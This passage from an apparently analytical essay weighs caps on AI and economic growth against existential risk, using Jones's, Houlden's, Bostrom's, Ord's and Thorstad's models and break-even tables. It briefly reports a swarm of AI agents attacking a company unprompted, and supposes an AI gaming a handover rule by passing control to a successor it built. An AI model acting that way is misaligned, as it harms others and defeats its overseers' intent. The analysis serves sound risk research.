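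Designers could instead build the expiry date into an AI's goals, as Goertzel proposes. This has one advantage over a human promise, because a machine with stable goals would not come to value power for its own sake or leave the decision to a less scrupulous successor. But the designers would have to specify those goals correctly the first time. Otherwise, the AI might technically comply by handing over control on the right date to a system it had built to continue the same policy.

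A renewal vote is more likely to end the cap if each extension requires a large majority. If two-thirds must agree, slightly more than a third of voters can end the cap. The authority could defeat the rule by choosing the voters, controlling what they learn or miscounting the result. Even in an honest vote, voters have a reason to extend the cap, because they can lift it at the next review but may be unable to undo the launch of a superintelligence. After a few generations, most voters would not know what growth had been like.

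Another safeguard is to lift the cap once AI passes agreed safety tests. An encouraging precedent is the pause that leading biologists called for in 1974 on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. But these scientists wanted to continue their research, and nobody's hold on power depended on the pause.

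Bostrom doubts that anyone could precisely specify sensible criteria for superintelligence. In his model of safety testing, the chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and a system with a 20% risk 33% of the time. Five passes would therefore be weak evidence of which system the testers had, and an authority that wanted to keep the cap could always ask for more tests. Under the AI-only cap, researchers would not have the advanced systems to test.

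Reviewers could check whether the authority was applying the criteria honestly, but under a singleton they would not be independent of it. The authority would control their access to data and laboratories, and could dismiss or imprison them. They might still persuade officials or the public, but they could not compel the authority to act.

Constitutions restrain some governments without help from a foreign power. Courts have no armies, yet presidents and ministers usually obey them, largely because a ruler needs the cooperation of soldiers, tax collectors and police officers, who may refuse an illegal order. Thompson adds that rulers sometimes limit their own powers to encourage people to invest. A promise to lift the cap could be credible for the same reason if the authority needed people to start building laboratories and training scientists before the cap ended.

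Both restraints weaken if machines take over enforcement and production. An authority with robot police does not need the consent of human officers, and one with robot factories does not need people to invest. As a rough starting point, an assessor might use the 10% chance of lifting per review for a cap whose enforcement depends on many willing people, and 2% or less for a cap that machines enforce. The lower chance would raise the cap's average duration from 30 years to 150 or more.

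## Finding the risk reduction at which a cap pays

Under Jones's assumptions, with γ at 2, a permanent AI-only cap lowers people's total welfare by about 5%, and a permanent zero-growth cap by about 12%. Either cap is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than its break-even risk.

### The test

Suppose that welfare after an existential catastrophe is zero. A cap is then worth having if:

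(1 − risk with cap) × welfare with cap > (1 − risk without cap) × welfare without cap

Each side multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by how well people live if they do avoid it. Rearranging gives the reduction in risk that the cap has to achieve:

reduction in risk > (1 − risk with cap) × share of welfare lost to the cap

A cap that lowers people's welfare by 5% and leaves no extinction risk must remove at least five percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. If a 50% risk remains under the cap, removing 2.5 points is enough, because people survive to bear the welfare loss in only half of all futures.

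Zero is a natural value to assign to extinction, but an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. If the catastrophe is a tyranny whose subjects still have lives worth living, a cap needs a larger risk reduction to break even than it would if the catastrophe were extinction. A smaller reduction is enough if their lives are worse than no life at all.

### Jones's two models

Jones considers the same trade-off in reverse and asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In his simple model, a society decides how long to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant forever.

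The society should keep growing until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk in this case. A year of life starts out worth six years of consumption and becomes more valuable as people get richer. Its value rises very slowly with logarithmic utility, but almost in proportion to consumption when γ is 2.

| γ | Time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
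|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is already less than the value of a year of life. The society should then never switch the AI on, for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration, so the useful result is how sharply the answer changes with them.

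His richer model doesn't need a yearly risk. People choose once between 2% growth forever and 10% growth forever, and choosing 10% carries a single risk of extinction that takes effect immediately. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Read the other way round, that cutoff is the break-even risk for a permanent AI-only cap that leaves no risk behind. With γ at 2 the calculation goes like this:

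1. Under the cap, income grows 2% a year, and total discounted welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
2. Without the cap, income grows 10% a year, and the total is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.
3. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Jones gives these cutoffs for different values of γ and different benefits from AI:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
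| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, the dispute over how fast AI could make the economy grow matters little for the cutoff once growth is high. Even unlimited wealth raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. The forecast matters more when growth is low. If AI would raise growth only from 2% to 3%, the cutoff is 1.5%.

The cutoff also depends on the value of a life year. With γ at 2, it is 8.7% if a year of life is worth three years of consumption, and 2.6% if a year is worth 12.

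Growiec and Prettner did a similar calculation and found far lower cutoffs for γ above 1. With 30% growth from AI and a 3% discount rate, their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2.

Much of the difference comes from how they value life, so their result is weaker independent support for caution than it looks. They measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ at 2, this makes a year of life worth some 47,000 years of consumption. Jones's figure of six comes from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, so his cutoffs are the better guide here.

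### Break-even risk for the sample caps

The next table extends Jones's formula to temporary caps, a halt to all growth and a ceiling on income, none of which he analyses. The permanent AI-only figures for γ of 2 and 3 match his, and every other entry is a new calculation. All entries assume a 2% discount rate, no medical gain from AI and no risk left under the cap. After a temporary cap ends, income grows 10% a year from its lower base.

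| Cap | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only, permanent | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| AI-only, 20 years | 12% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| AI-only, 2 years | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Zero-growth, permanent | 45% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Zero-growth, 20 years | 15% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Tenfold ceiling, permanent | 29% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

The welfare cost of the tenfold ceiling depends most on γ. With γ at 2, the ceiling still allows nine-tenths of the yearly welfare that growth could add, but with logarithmic utility it prevents an endless series of doublings, each as valuable as the last.

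Early growth matters most when γ is 2, so the break-even risk for the 20-year AI-only cap is more than half that for the permanent one. This is also why doubt about whether a cap will end raises its break-even risk only moderately. If a review every three years has a 10% chance of ending the AI-only cap, the cap lasts 30 years on average and its break-even risk is 2.7%. If the chance is 2%, the cap lasts 150 years on average and its break-even risk is 4.2%.

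The invented probabilities used earlier for each cap's effect on risk show how the test works when a cap leaves some risk. The AI-only cap cut the total risk from 16% to 10%. With γ at 2, it needed a cut of 4.4 percentage points, so its six-point cut passed. The zero-growth cap cut the risk by seven points but needed 11.1, so it failed. The tenfold ceiling cut the risk by only two points but passed because it needed 0.7.

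### When a cap also blocks medicine

The table assumes that AI would halve the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, as in Jones's more optimistic case, and keeps γ at 2. Only the 29.0% is Jones's own figure.

| Cap | Cap blocks the new medicine | Cap allows it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only, permanent | 29.0% | 4.3% |
| AI-only, 20 years | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| AI-only, 2 years | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Zero-growth, permanent | 34.5% | 12.7% |
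| Zero-growth, 20 years | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| Tenfold ceiling, permanent | 26.0% | 0.9% |

The difference is so large because growth can only raise a year's welfare from 6 towards 7, while medicine adds whole years. In the model, the death rate is part of the discount rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. A constant stream of welfare is worth 50 times its yearly amount at 2% (1/0.02) and about 67 times at 1.5% (1/0.015). A cap that blocks the medicine therefore loses a quarter of all discounted welfare, including the value of being alive at an ordinary income. To make up for that, the cap would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points.

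The tenfold ceiling's figure, 26% or 0.9%, therefore depends almost entirely on whether the authority lets people have the medicine. If the ceiling applies only to income, the lower figure is probably closer. The AI-only cap is more likely to fall near its higher figure, because AI that does general research would be hard to exempt.

### How the model's simplifications affect the answer

Jones's richer model places the whole risk of extinction at the start, when people have the most to lose, but most estimates of AI risk cover a period such as the next century. If the catastrophe came 50 years from now, people would already have enjoyed those years of life and growth, and at a 2% discount rate the years lost afterward would count for much less. With γ at 2 and no medical gain, the permanent AI-only cap would then have to prevent a 13% risk to be worthwhile, rather than 4.9%.

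Anyone using the test should ask when the danger would arrive as well as how large it is, because the timing can change whether a cap passes. In the invented example, the AI-only cap lowered the century's risk by six points. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, that cap needs a reduction of about 11 points, so it fails. The tenfold ceiling still passes, but only just.

The model also holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. The extra people account for much of the welfare that medicine adds. If births fell enough to keep population growth unchanged, the formula would give medicine no value, and the cutoff would return to 4.9%. A value of zero can't be right either, since people value living longer even if others would have taken their place.

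The blogger harsimony (2024) relaxed this assumption in several ways in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. When AI doubled population growth from 1% to 2% a year and also provided unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk rose to 52%, from 30% in the original model. The acceptable risk was 36% if welfare depended on the logarithm of population, and 8% if extra people added even less than that.

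As harsimony points out, the 52% version would recommend taking almost any risk if the population grew fast enough. A society that followed this rule through several such decisions would almost certainly destroy itself. Even five gambles, each with a 30% risk of destruction, would leave only a 17% chance of survival.

Like Bostrom's simple model, Jones's model values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse than that, and that treating it as worse would make the cutoffs more conservative. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this feeling evolved because having children protects a family line against one person's death, but nothing protects it against everyone's death. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone, the break-even risk for the permanent AI-only cap falls from 4.9% to about 2.4%.

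### Houlden's extension

In Jones's simple model, the economy doesn't grow when AI is off. In Houlden's (2024) extension of Jones's paper, also titled *'The AI Dilemma'*, the economy grows 2% a year without AI, and the risk is spread over the years in which AI runs.

The planner is now more cautious because AI adds eight percentage points of growth rather than ten, and because extinction destroys a future that would have kept getting richer even without AI. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and almost logarithmic utility, the optimal period for running the AI fell from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner went from using AI to never using it.

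Houlden then considered pauses, assuming that AI would bring 30% growth. A six-month pause lowered the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. The greatest gain was 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, and some losses were around 0.4%.

In the version where the planner could choose the length of the pause, each year of waiting cut the risk by 10% or 20%. The original results supported a pause only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had selected options that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in cases where the original results had none.

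A new calculation uses a γ of 2, a 2% discount rate and a yearly risk that starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. With 30% growth from AI and 2% without it, the best pause lasts roughly 14 years and raises welfare by about 1%. So the original results shouldn't count as evidence that a pause is worthwhile only when γ or the discount rate is low.

This calculation assumes that waiting itself makes AI safer, which Houlden doubts. He says a pause should come with investment in safety research. He also says his model leaves out another possible benefit of a pause, the time to learn how dangerous AI is.

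### A slowdown of a year or two

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a short delay. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that gaining "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to.

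His plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Pacing should therefore cost less than a two-year AI-only cap, which withholds all the growth from advanced AI while it lasts.

Even that cap has a break-even risk of only 0.4% with γ at 2, or 1.3% if it also delays a halving of the death rate by two years. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the low end of Amodei's estimate, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk to about 9.7%, or to 8.8% if it also delays the fall in the death rate. A two-year slowdown that limited growth to 6% instead of 10% would break even at about 0.2%.

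So the economic cost of a delay this short is easy to justify if the delay makes AI safer, but it is much less certain that it would. Gan models a rule that limits research on more capable AI to 7.7% of a developer's compute, which lengthens an 18-month transition to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems.

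The effect of a delay on risk also depends on when it starts. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that paused for 12 months at the start of the transition and moved its research compute to safety would reduce the risk from 75% to 15%. A pause that began in the last weeks of the transition would increase the risk, because the existing system would already be dangerous and there would be little danger left that new knowledge could prevent.

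Some people who favour a delay think a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan uses. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

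The break-even test doesn't rule out a 20-year cap. Extending the AI-only cap from two years to 20 raises its break-even risk by 2.3 percentage points, or by about nine if the cap also holds back medicine. Someone who puts the danger near 75% could easily believe that the extra 18 years would remove nine points of it. For someone who puts it at 3%, a nine-point reduction is impossible, and even 2.3 points would be most of the risk.

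### The cheapest measure that protects as well

A cap can pass the break-even test and still be a bad choice, because the test compares it only with doing nothing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it, because the danger depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed.

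An assessor can take this objection into account by replacing "without cap" in the test with the best available alternative. A cap is worth having only if:

(1 − risk with cap) × welfare with cap > (1 − risk with alternative) × welfare with alternative

If two measures give the same protection, the authority should choose the one that reduces welfare less. If the cap gives more protection than the alternative, only the extra protection counts in its favour.

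In Gan's scenario, at the productivity he assumes for safety research, the cheapest plan spends 7.5 months on safety before development resumes. It costs customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years and leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. With γ at 2 and no medical gain, a permanent AI-only cap would have to bring the total risk below about 3.5% to be better than this plan, even if the plan delayed AI-driven growth by a full year.

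A more expensive version of Gan's plan leaves a 2% risk. The permanent cap would do worse even if it eliminated all risk, because its 4.9% welfare loss is larger than the 2% risk it would remove. If the cap also blocked medicine that halved the death rate, it would do worse than either plan. These comparisons depend on Gan's figures, and they would favour the cap if safety research turned out to be much less productive.

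The three sample caps are also alternatives to one another, so the next table compares them. It uses the earlier invented probabilities of catastrophe and multiplies the chance of avoiding it by the welfare people would then have. It keeps γ at 2 and treats all the risk as immediate.

| Measure | Total risk | Expected welfare, no medical gain | Expected welfare if AI can halve the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
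| No cap | 16% | 287 | 385 |
| AI-only cap, medicine blocked | 10% | 293 | 293 |
| AI-only cap, medicine exempt | 10% | 293 | 394 |
| Zero-growth cap, medicine blocked | 9% | 273 | 273 |
| Tenfold ceiling, medicine allowed | 14% | 292 | 390 |

The zero-growth cap reduces risk the most but has the worst result. It lowers the risk by only one percentage point more than the AI-only cap does. Without any medical gain, it would have to bring the total risk below 2.5% to do better than the AI-only cap. The AI-only cap and the tenfold ceiling have almost the same result, even though one removes three times as much risk as the other.

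If AI can halve the death rate, blocking the medicine loses far more welfare than any of these caps gains through safety. The medical exemption then makes the AI-only cap the best of the five options, but the table assumes that the exemption is complete and adds no danger. If the exemption raised the total risk from 10% to 11%, the AI-only cap would fall slightly behind the tenfold ceiling. At 12%, it would be barely better than no cap.

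## Counting future generations

At a discount rate of 2%, welfare more than a century from now makes up only about 14% of the value of a future in which welfare stays constant. The impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, and most moral philosophers reject discounting people's welfare just because they live later. If they are right, nearly everything at stake lies in the distant future, and whether a cap ever ends matters far more than how much it reduces income.

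### Bostrom on astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. His larger estimate includes simulated people:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars.
2. With advanced technology, each star could power about 10^42 computer operations a second.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations a second, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38.
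4. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 for every second.

Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use his smaller estimate, which assumes that each star would support 10 billion biological humans. By that estimate, every second of delay would still prevent more than 10 trillion lives.

Bostrom argues against haste despite these figures, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 10 million years is 1% of a billion, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

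On this reasoning, temporary caps reduce long-run welfare by almost nothing. A 20-year AI-only cap sets income back by about 16 years. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, the cap breaks even when it lowers existential risk by about one in 60 million. Under Jones's assumptions, with γ at 2 and no medical gain, it had to lower the risk by 2.7 percentage points to break even.

A long temporary cap can still do great harm by prolonging state risk. If it exposes humanity to a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe for 150 years longer than necessary, the chance of catastrophe in those extra years is about 14%. The expected loss from that risk is nearly a million times the loss from the delay itself.

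### When a cap never ends

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

- **Human extinction.**
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is bad and beyond repair.
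- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

A zero-growth cap or tenfold ceiling that never ended would be permanent stagnation.

The AI-only cap is harder to classify, because income keeps growing. If humanity would need 500 years to reach technological maturity at 10% growth and 2,500 years at 2%, the cap delays it by 2,000 years, or 0.0002% of a billion years. But growth might fade without machines to do research, and technological maturity presumably includes advanced AI. A permanent ban would probably also rule out Bostrom's simulated people, who make up all but one part in 10^15 of his larger estimate.

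Suppose a cap lasts for ever with probability p and then forfeits a share s of the future's value. If it ends, the delay costs almost nothing, so the expected loss is p × s. The cap is worth having if:

reduction in other existential risk > (1 − other risk with cap) × p × s

When little other risk remains, the required reduction is simply about p × s. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Chance that the cap lasts for ever | s = 14% | s = 50% | s close to 100% |
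|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 7 | 25 | 50 |

The value of s depends largely on whether a future with more people is better. If only the quality of each life matters and γ is 2, the zero-growth cap keeps annual welfare at 6 when it could have approached 7, so s is about 14%. For the tenfold ceiling, s is 1.4%.

If the number of lives matters too, s is close to 100% for both caps, assuming they keep people on Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, estimates that about 10^17 people would live if humanity survived on Earth for the planet's remaining billion years. Bostrom's biological settlers would number about 10^30 over the same period, so about one person would live on Earth for every 10 trillion who could have lived as settlers.

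Still, 10^17 lives are far more than extinction would leave. Someone who thinks additional lives add less value when there are already very many could reasonably consider a permanent cap much better than extinction, even though Bostrom puts both in the same broad category.

The test is demanding under the invented probabilities used earlier. The AI-only cap reduced total risk from 16% to 10%. If s is close to 100%, that cap passes only if its chance of lasting for ever is below about 7%. The limit is about 8% for the zero-growth cap and only 2% for the tenfold ceiling, which passed under Jones's discounting. These limits assume that "lasting misrule" in the earlier figures did not already include a cap that never ends.

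Here p is the chance that a cap is never lifted, not the chance that it outlasts a century. Even a cap that lasted 10,000 years would cover only 0.001% of a billion years. A cap with a small but steady chance of ending at each review will end eventually, so its p is zero. The danger comes from a cap that nobody will ever be able or willing to lift, perhaps because a machine with unchangeable goals enforces it.

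### Ord on advancing progress

Bostrom assumes that the lifespan of galaxies fixes when humanity's future ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord asks what happens if the end depends on progress itself. He imagines every part of civilisation's development happening a year earlier. A temporary cap on growth does roughly the reverse, and Ord applies the same mathematics to delays in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

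If the end date is fixed, for example by the sun burning out, a year's delay adds a year at today's quality of life and removes a year at the final quality. The good years arrive later but don't last any longer, so the delay shortens the best part of the future:

loss from a year's delay = value of a final year − value of a present year

If humanity will end because of something it invents, the delay postpones the end as well. The whole future moves later, and people gain an extra year at today's quality of life.

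Suppose final years are ten times as good as present ones. The 16-year setback from a 20-year AI-only cap then loses the equivalent of 144 present years if the end date is fixed, and gains 16 if the end date is delayed by the same amount. The expected loss and gain are equal when the chance of a fixed end date is 10%. Ord gives the same 10% figure for advancing progress, and thinks the high value of later years may be a good way to rescue the case for progress. He stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad.

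The value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity lasts but, as Ord points out, the loss and the gain do not. The longer the future might be, the less a delay matters compared with preventing extinction.

There may also be state risk, a danger that recurs every year the world remains in a vulnerable state. If that risk is 0.1% a year, each year of delay loses an expected million years of a billion-year future, which would outweigh the gain from postponing the end.

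A permanent AI-only cap slows progress continuously instead of delaying it once. If humanity would end through a fatal invention at some level of technology, people would spend about five times as long at every stage before reaching that level. If humanity would instead end on a fixed date, they might never reach the later stages.

Ord's argument gives little support to a permanent zero-growth cap. He says it doesn't challenge the claim that progress is better than stasis. He is more open to advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as moral and institutional progress ahead of technology. A compute limit that left most research unrestricted would be closer to that idea than a limit on income.

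### Jones's results with less discounting

Jones also models a society that gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.55%. He assumes that AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, immediately provides unlimited consumption. The table shows the largest extinction risk he finds worth accepting.

| γ | No medical gain, 2% rate | No medical gain, 0.55% rate | Half the death rate, 2% rate | Half the death rate, 0.55% rate |
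|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

The rates in the column headings apply without AI. Halving the death rate lowers each of them by another half a percentage point.

If AI brings no medical gain, the acceptable risk of extinction approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary 2% growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit on welfare, so AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction would eliminate all welfare in every later year.

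That reasoning does not apply to a permanent zero-growth cap, which keeps people below the limit forever. When γ is 2, the cap's break-even risk rises from 12.2% at a 2% discount rate to about 14% as the rate approaches zero.

Lower discounting has the opposite effect when there is a medical gain. At a discount rate of 0.55%, a steady stream of welfare is worth about 182 times its yearly amount. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the discount rate falls to 0.05% and the same stream is worth 2,000 times its yearly amount. The future with AI is therefore about 11 times as valuable, and a society that maximised expected welfare would accept a risk of up to about 91% to get it.

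Extra people cause this reversal, because a lower death rate makes the model's population grow faster forever. As the discount rate approaches zero, the value of the faster-growing population approaches infinity, while that of the slower-growing one stays finite.

Jones argues that permanently faster growth isn't essential. In his example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, and nobody discounts the future. The population doubles once and then stays constant, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. That is far below 91%, and the example still requires room for twice as many people.

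Limited space also explains why Bostrom and Jones value a delay so differently. With Jones's lower discount rates and halved death rate, waiting 20 years for AI reduces the value of the future by almost 10%, mainly because the population stays about 10% smaller permanently. In Bostrom's calculation, a 20-year delay reduces it by one part in 50 million, because humanity eventually fills the supercluster whether it starts early or late. Bostrom's assumption is more plausible over such long periods. Even growing at half a percent a year, a population of 10 billion would reach his figure of 10^23 in about 6,000 years.

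Jones's cutoffs also concern a choice between using AI now and never using it. They don't justify launching at a 90% risk if waiting would make AI safer. Even under his assumptions, a 20-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 90% to below about 89%.

### Thorstad's objections

Bostrom's argument is strongest if humanity will be fairly safe once it gets through the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest model he considers, every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

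v × (1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century in either case, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less of a future to save.

Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. People who think humanity will face high risks for a long time therefore have the least reason to expect an astronomical benefit from reducing them now.

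*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) adds that estimates often confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over humanity's future, ignore other dangers, and neglect how populations change. For example, if the risk is 1% every century, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 0.0043%. Removing the first century's risk entirely raises that to only about 0.0044%. Bostrom's one percentage point is a reduction in total risk, which is much harder to achieve than the same reduction in one century's risk.

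Thorstad's objections remove the astronomical benefit, but a cap might still be worthwhile. Suppose a century-long zero-growth cap cuts the century's risk from 20% to 10%. In the simple model, the cap breaks even if it lowers the century's value by about 56%. With γ at 2 and no medical gain, it would lower that value by at most about 14%.

A permanent cap can be worthwhile even under Thorstad's pessimistic model. If a singleton cut the risk from 20% to 2% in every century, the future would be worth 49 centuries instead of four, which would justify the cap even if it removed nine-tenths of each century's value. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now could affect risk in very distant centuries, though a singleton might be an exception because it could prevent threats to its own supremacy.

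The main reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall sharply. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad agrees that this is the best reply but thinks the evidence for it is weak. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) suggests that the arguments that don't appeal to AI aren't strong enough.

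Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model provides one such argument, but people in it become safer by becoming richer, so a cap on growth would prolong the perils. Someone who defends a temporary cap on these grounds has to explain how the world will become safer while the cap is in force, for example through research on AI safety.

### Can anyone predict such distant effects?

Many actions have no lasting effect. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of the light bulb, which somebody else would probably have invented soon after if Edison had not. A temporary cap on growth might similarly do no lasting harm if people later caught up, and a treaty that prevented one disaster might only allow another to happen.

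Ord replies that existential catastrophes are different because they could happen in our own time, would rule out recovery, and are preventable. This is a good reason to expect lasting effects from preventing extinction, and an equally good reason to worry about a growth cap that can never be lifted.

Even if the effects last, their value may depend on guesses about very small probabilities. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* considers a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans will settle the galaxy and sustain a population a billion times as large as today's for billions of years. In expectation, that chance is worth at least a million years of the present population's welfare. If the chance were one in a quadrillion, the value would be 1,000 times smaller, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two probabilities.

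One answer is to discount the distant future because people know so little about it. In that paper, the future is worth about 19,000 years of the present population's welfare at a discount rate of 0.05% a year, and 95 years at a rate of 1.4%. A 20-year delay could therefore be trivial or serious, depending on the rate.

Ord would instead assign probabilities to different futures, because a fixed discount rate cannot account for dangers that change over time or that people can reduce. He adds that impatience is a poor reason to discount, since experiments suggest people are roughly indifferent to when benefits reach others, including future generations.

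The p × s test avoids part of this problem because it compares fractions of the same future. An assessor needs to know whether that future contains 10^17 lives or 10^30 only to estimate s. But p is still a forecast about politics and technology over a very long period, and an assessor can't check it against any historical record.

### People who may never exist

Someone who holds a person-affecting view may object that extinction deprives unborn people of nothing, because they never exist. On that view, Bostrom says, extinction is bad because it shortens existing lives, by about 40 years each when he was writing. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would not outweigh everything else. Speed also matters more on this view, as in Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

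The person-affecting view also weakens the objection to permanent caps. Almost any major policy changes who has children and when, so after a few generations different people are born. Most people born under a zero-growth cap would never have existed without it. As long as their lives were worth living, the cap would not have made them worse off, even if it kept every generation poor and sick for a million years.

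Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject the view. A policy that leads to poor and sick generations seems worse than one that leads to different people who are rich and healthy, even if no individual can complain. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Impersonal views solve it by comparing how well people live under each policy, whoever they are.

A defender of the person-affecting view could reply that this shows only that future people should have good lives if they exist, not that anyone should ensure they exist. On this intermediate view, every later generation's losses under a permanent cap count, but the lives that extinction would prevent do not. It is therefore less favourable to a permanent cap than either of the other two views.
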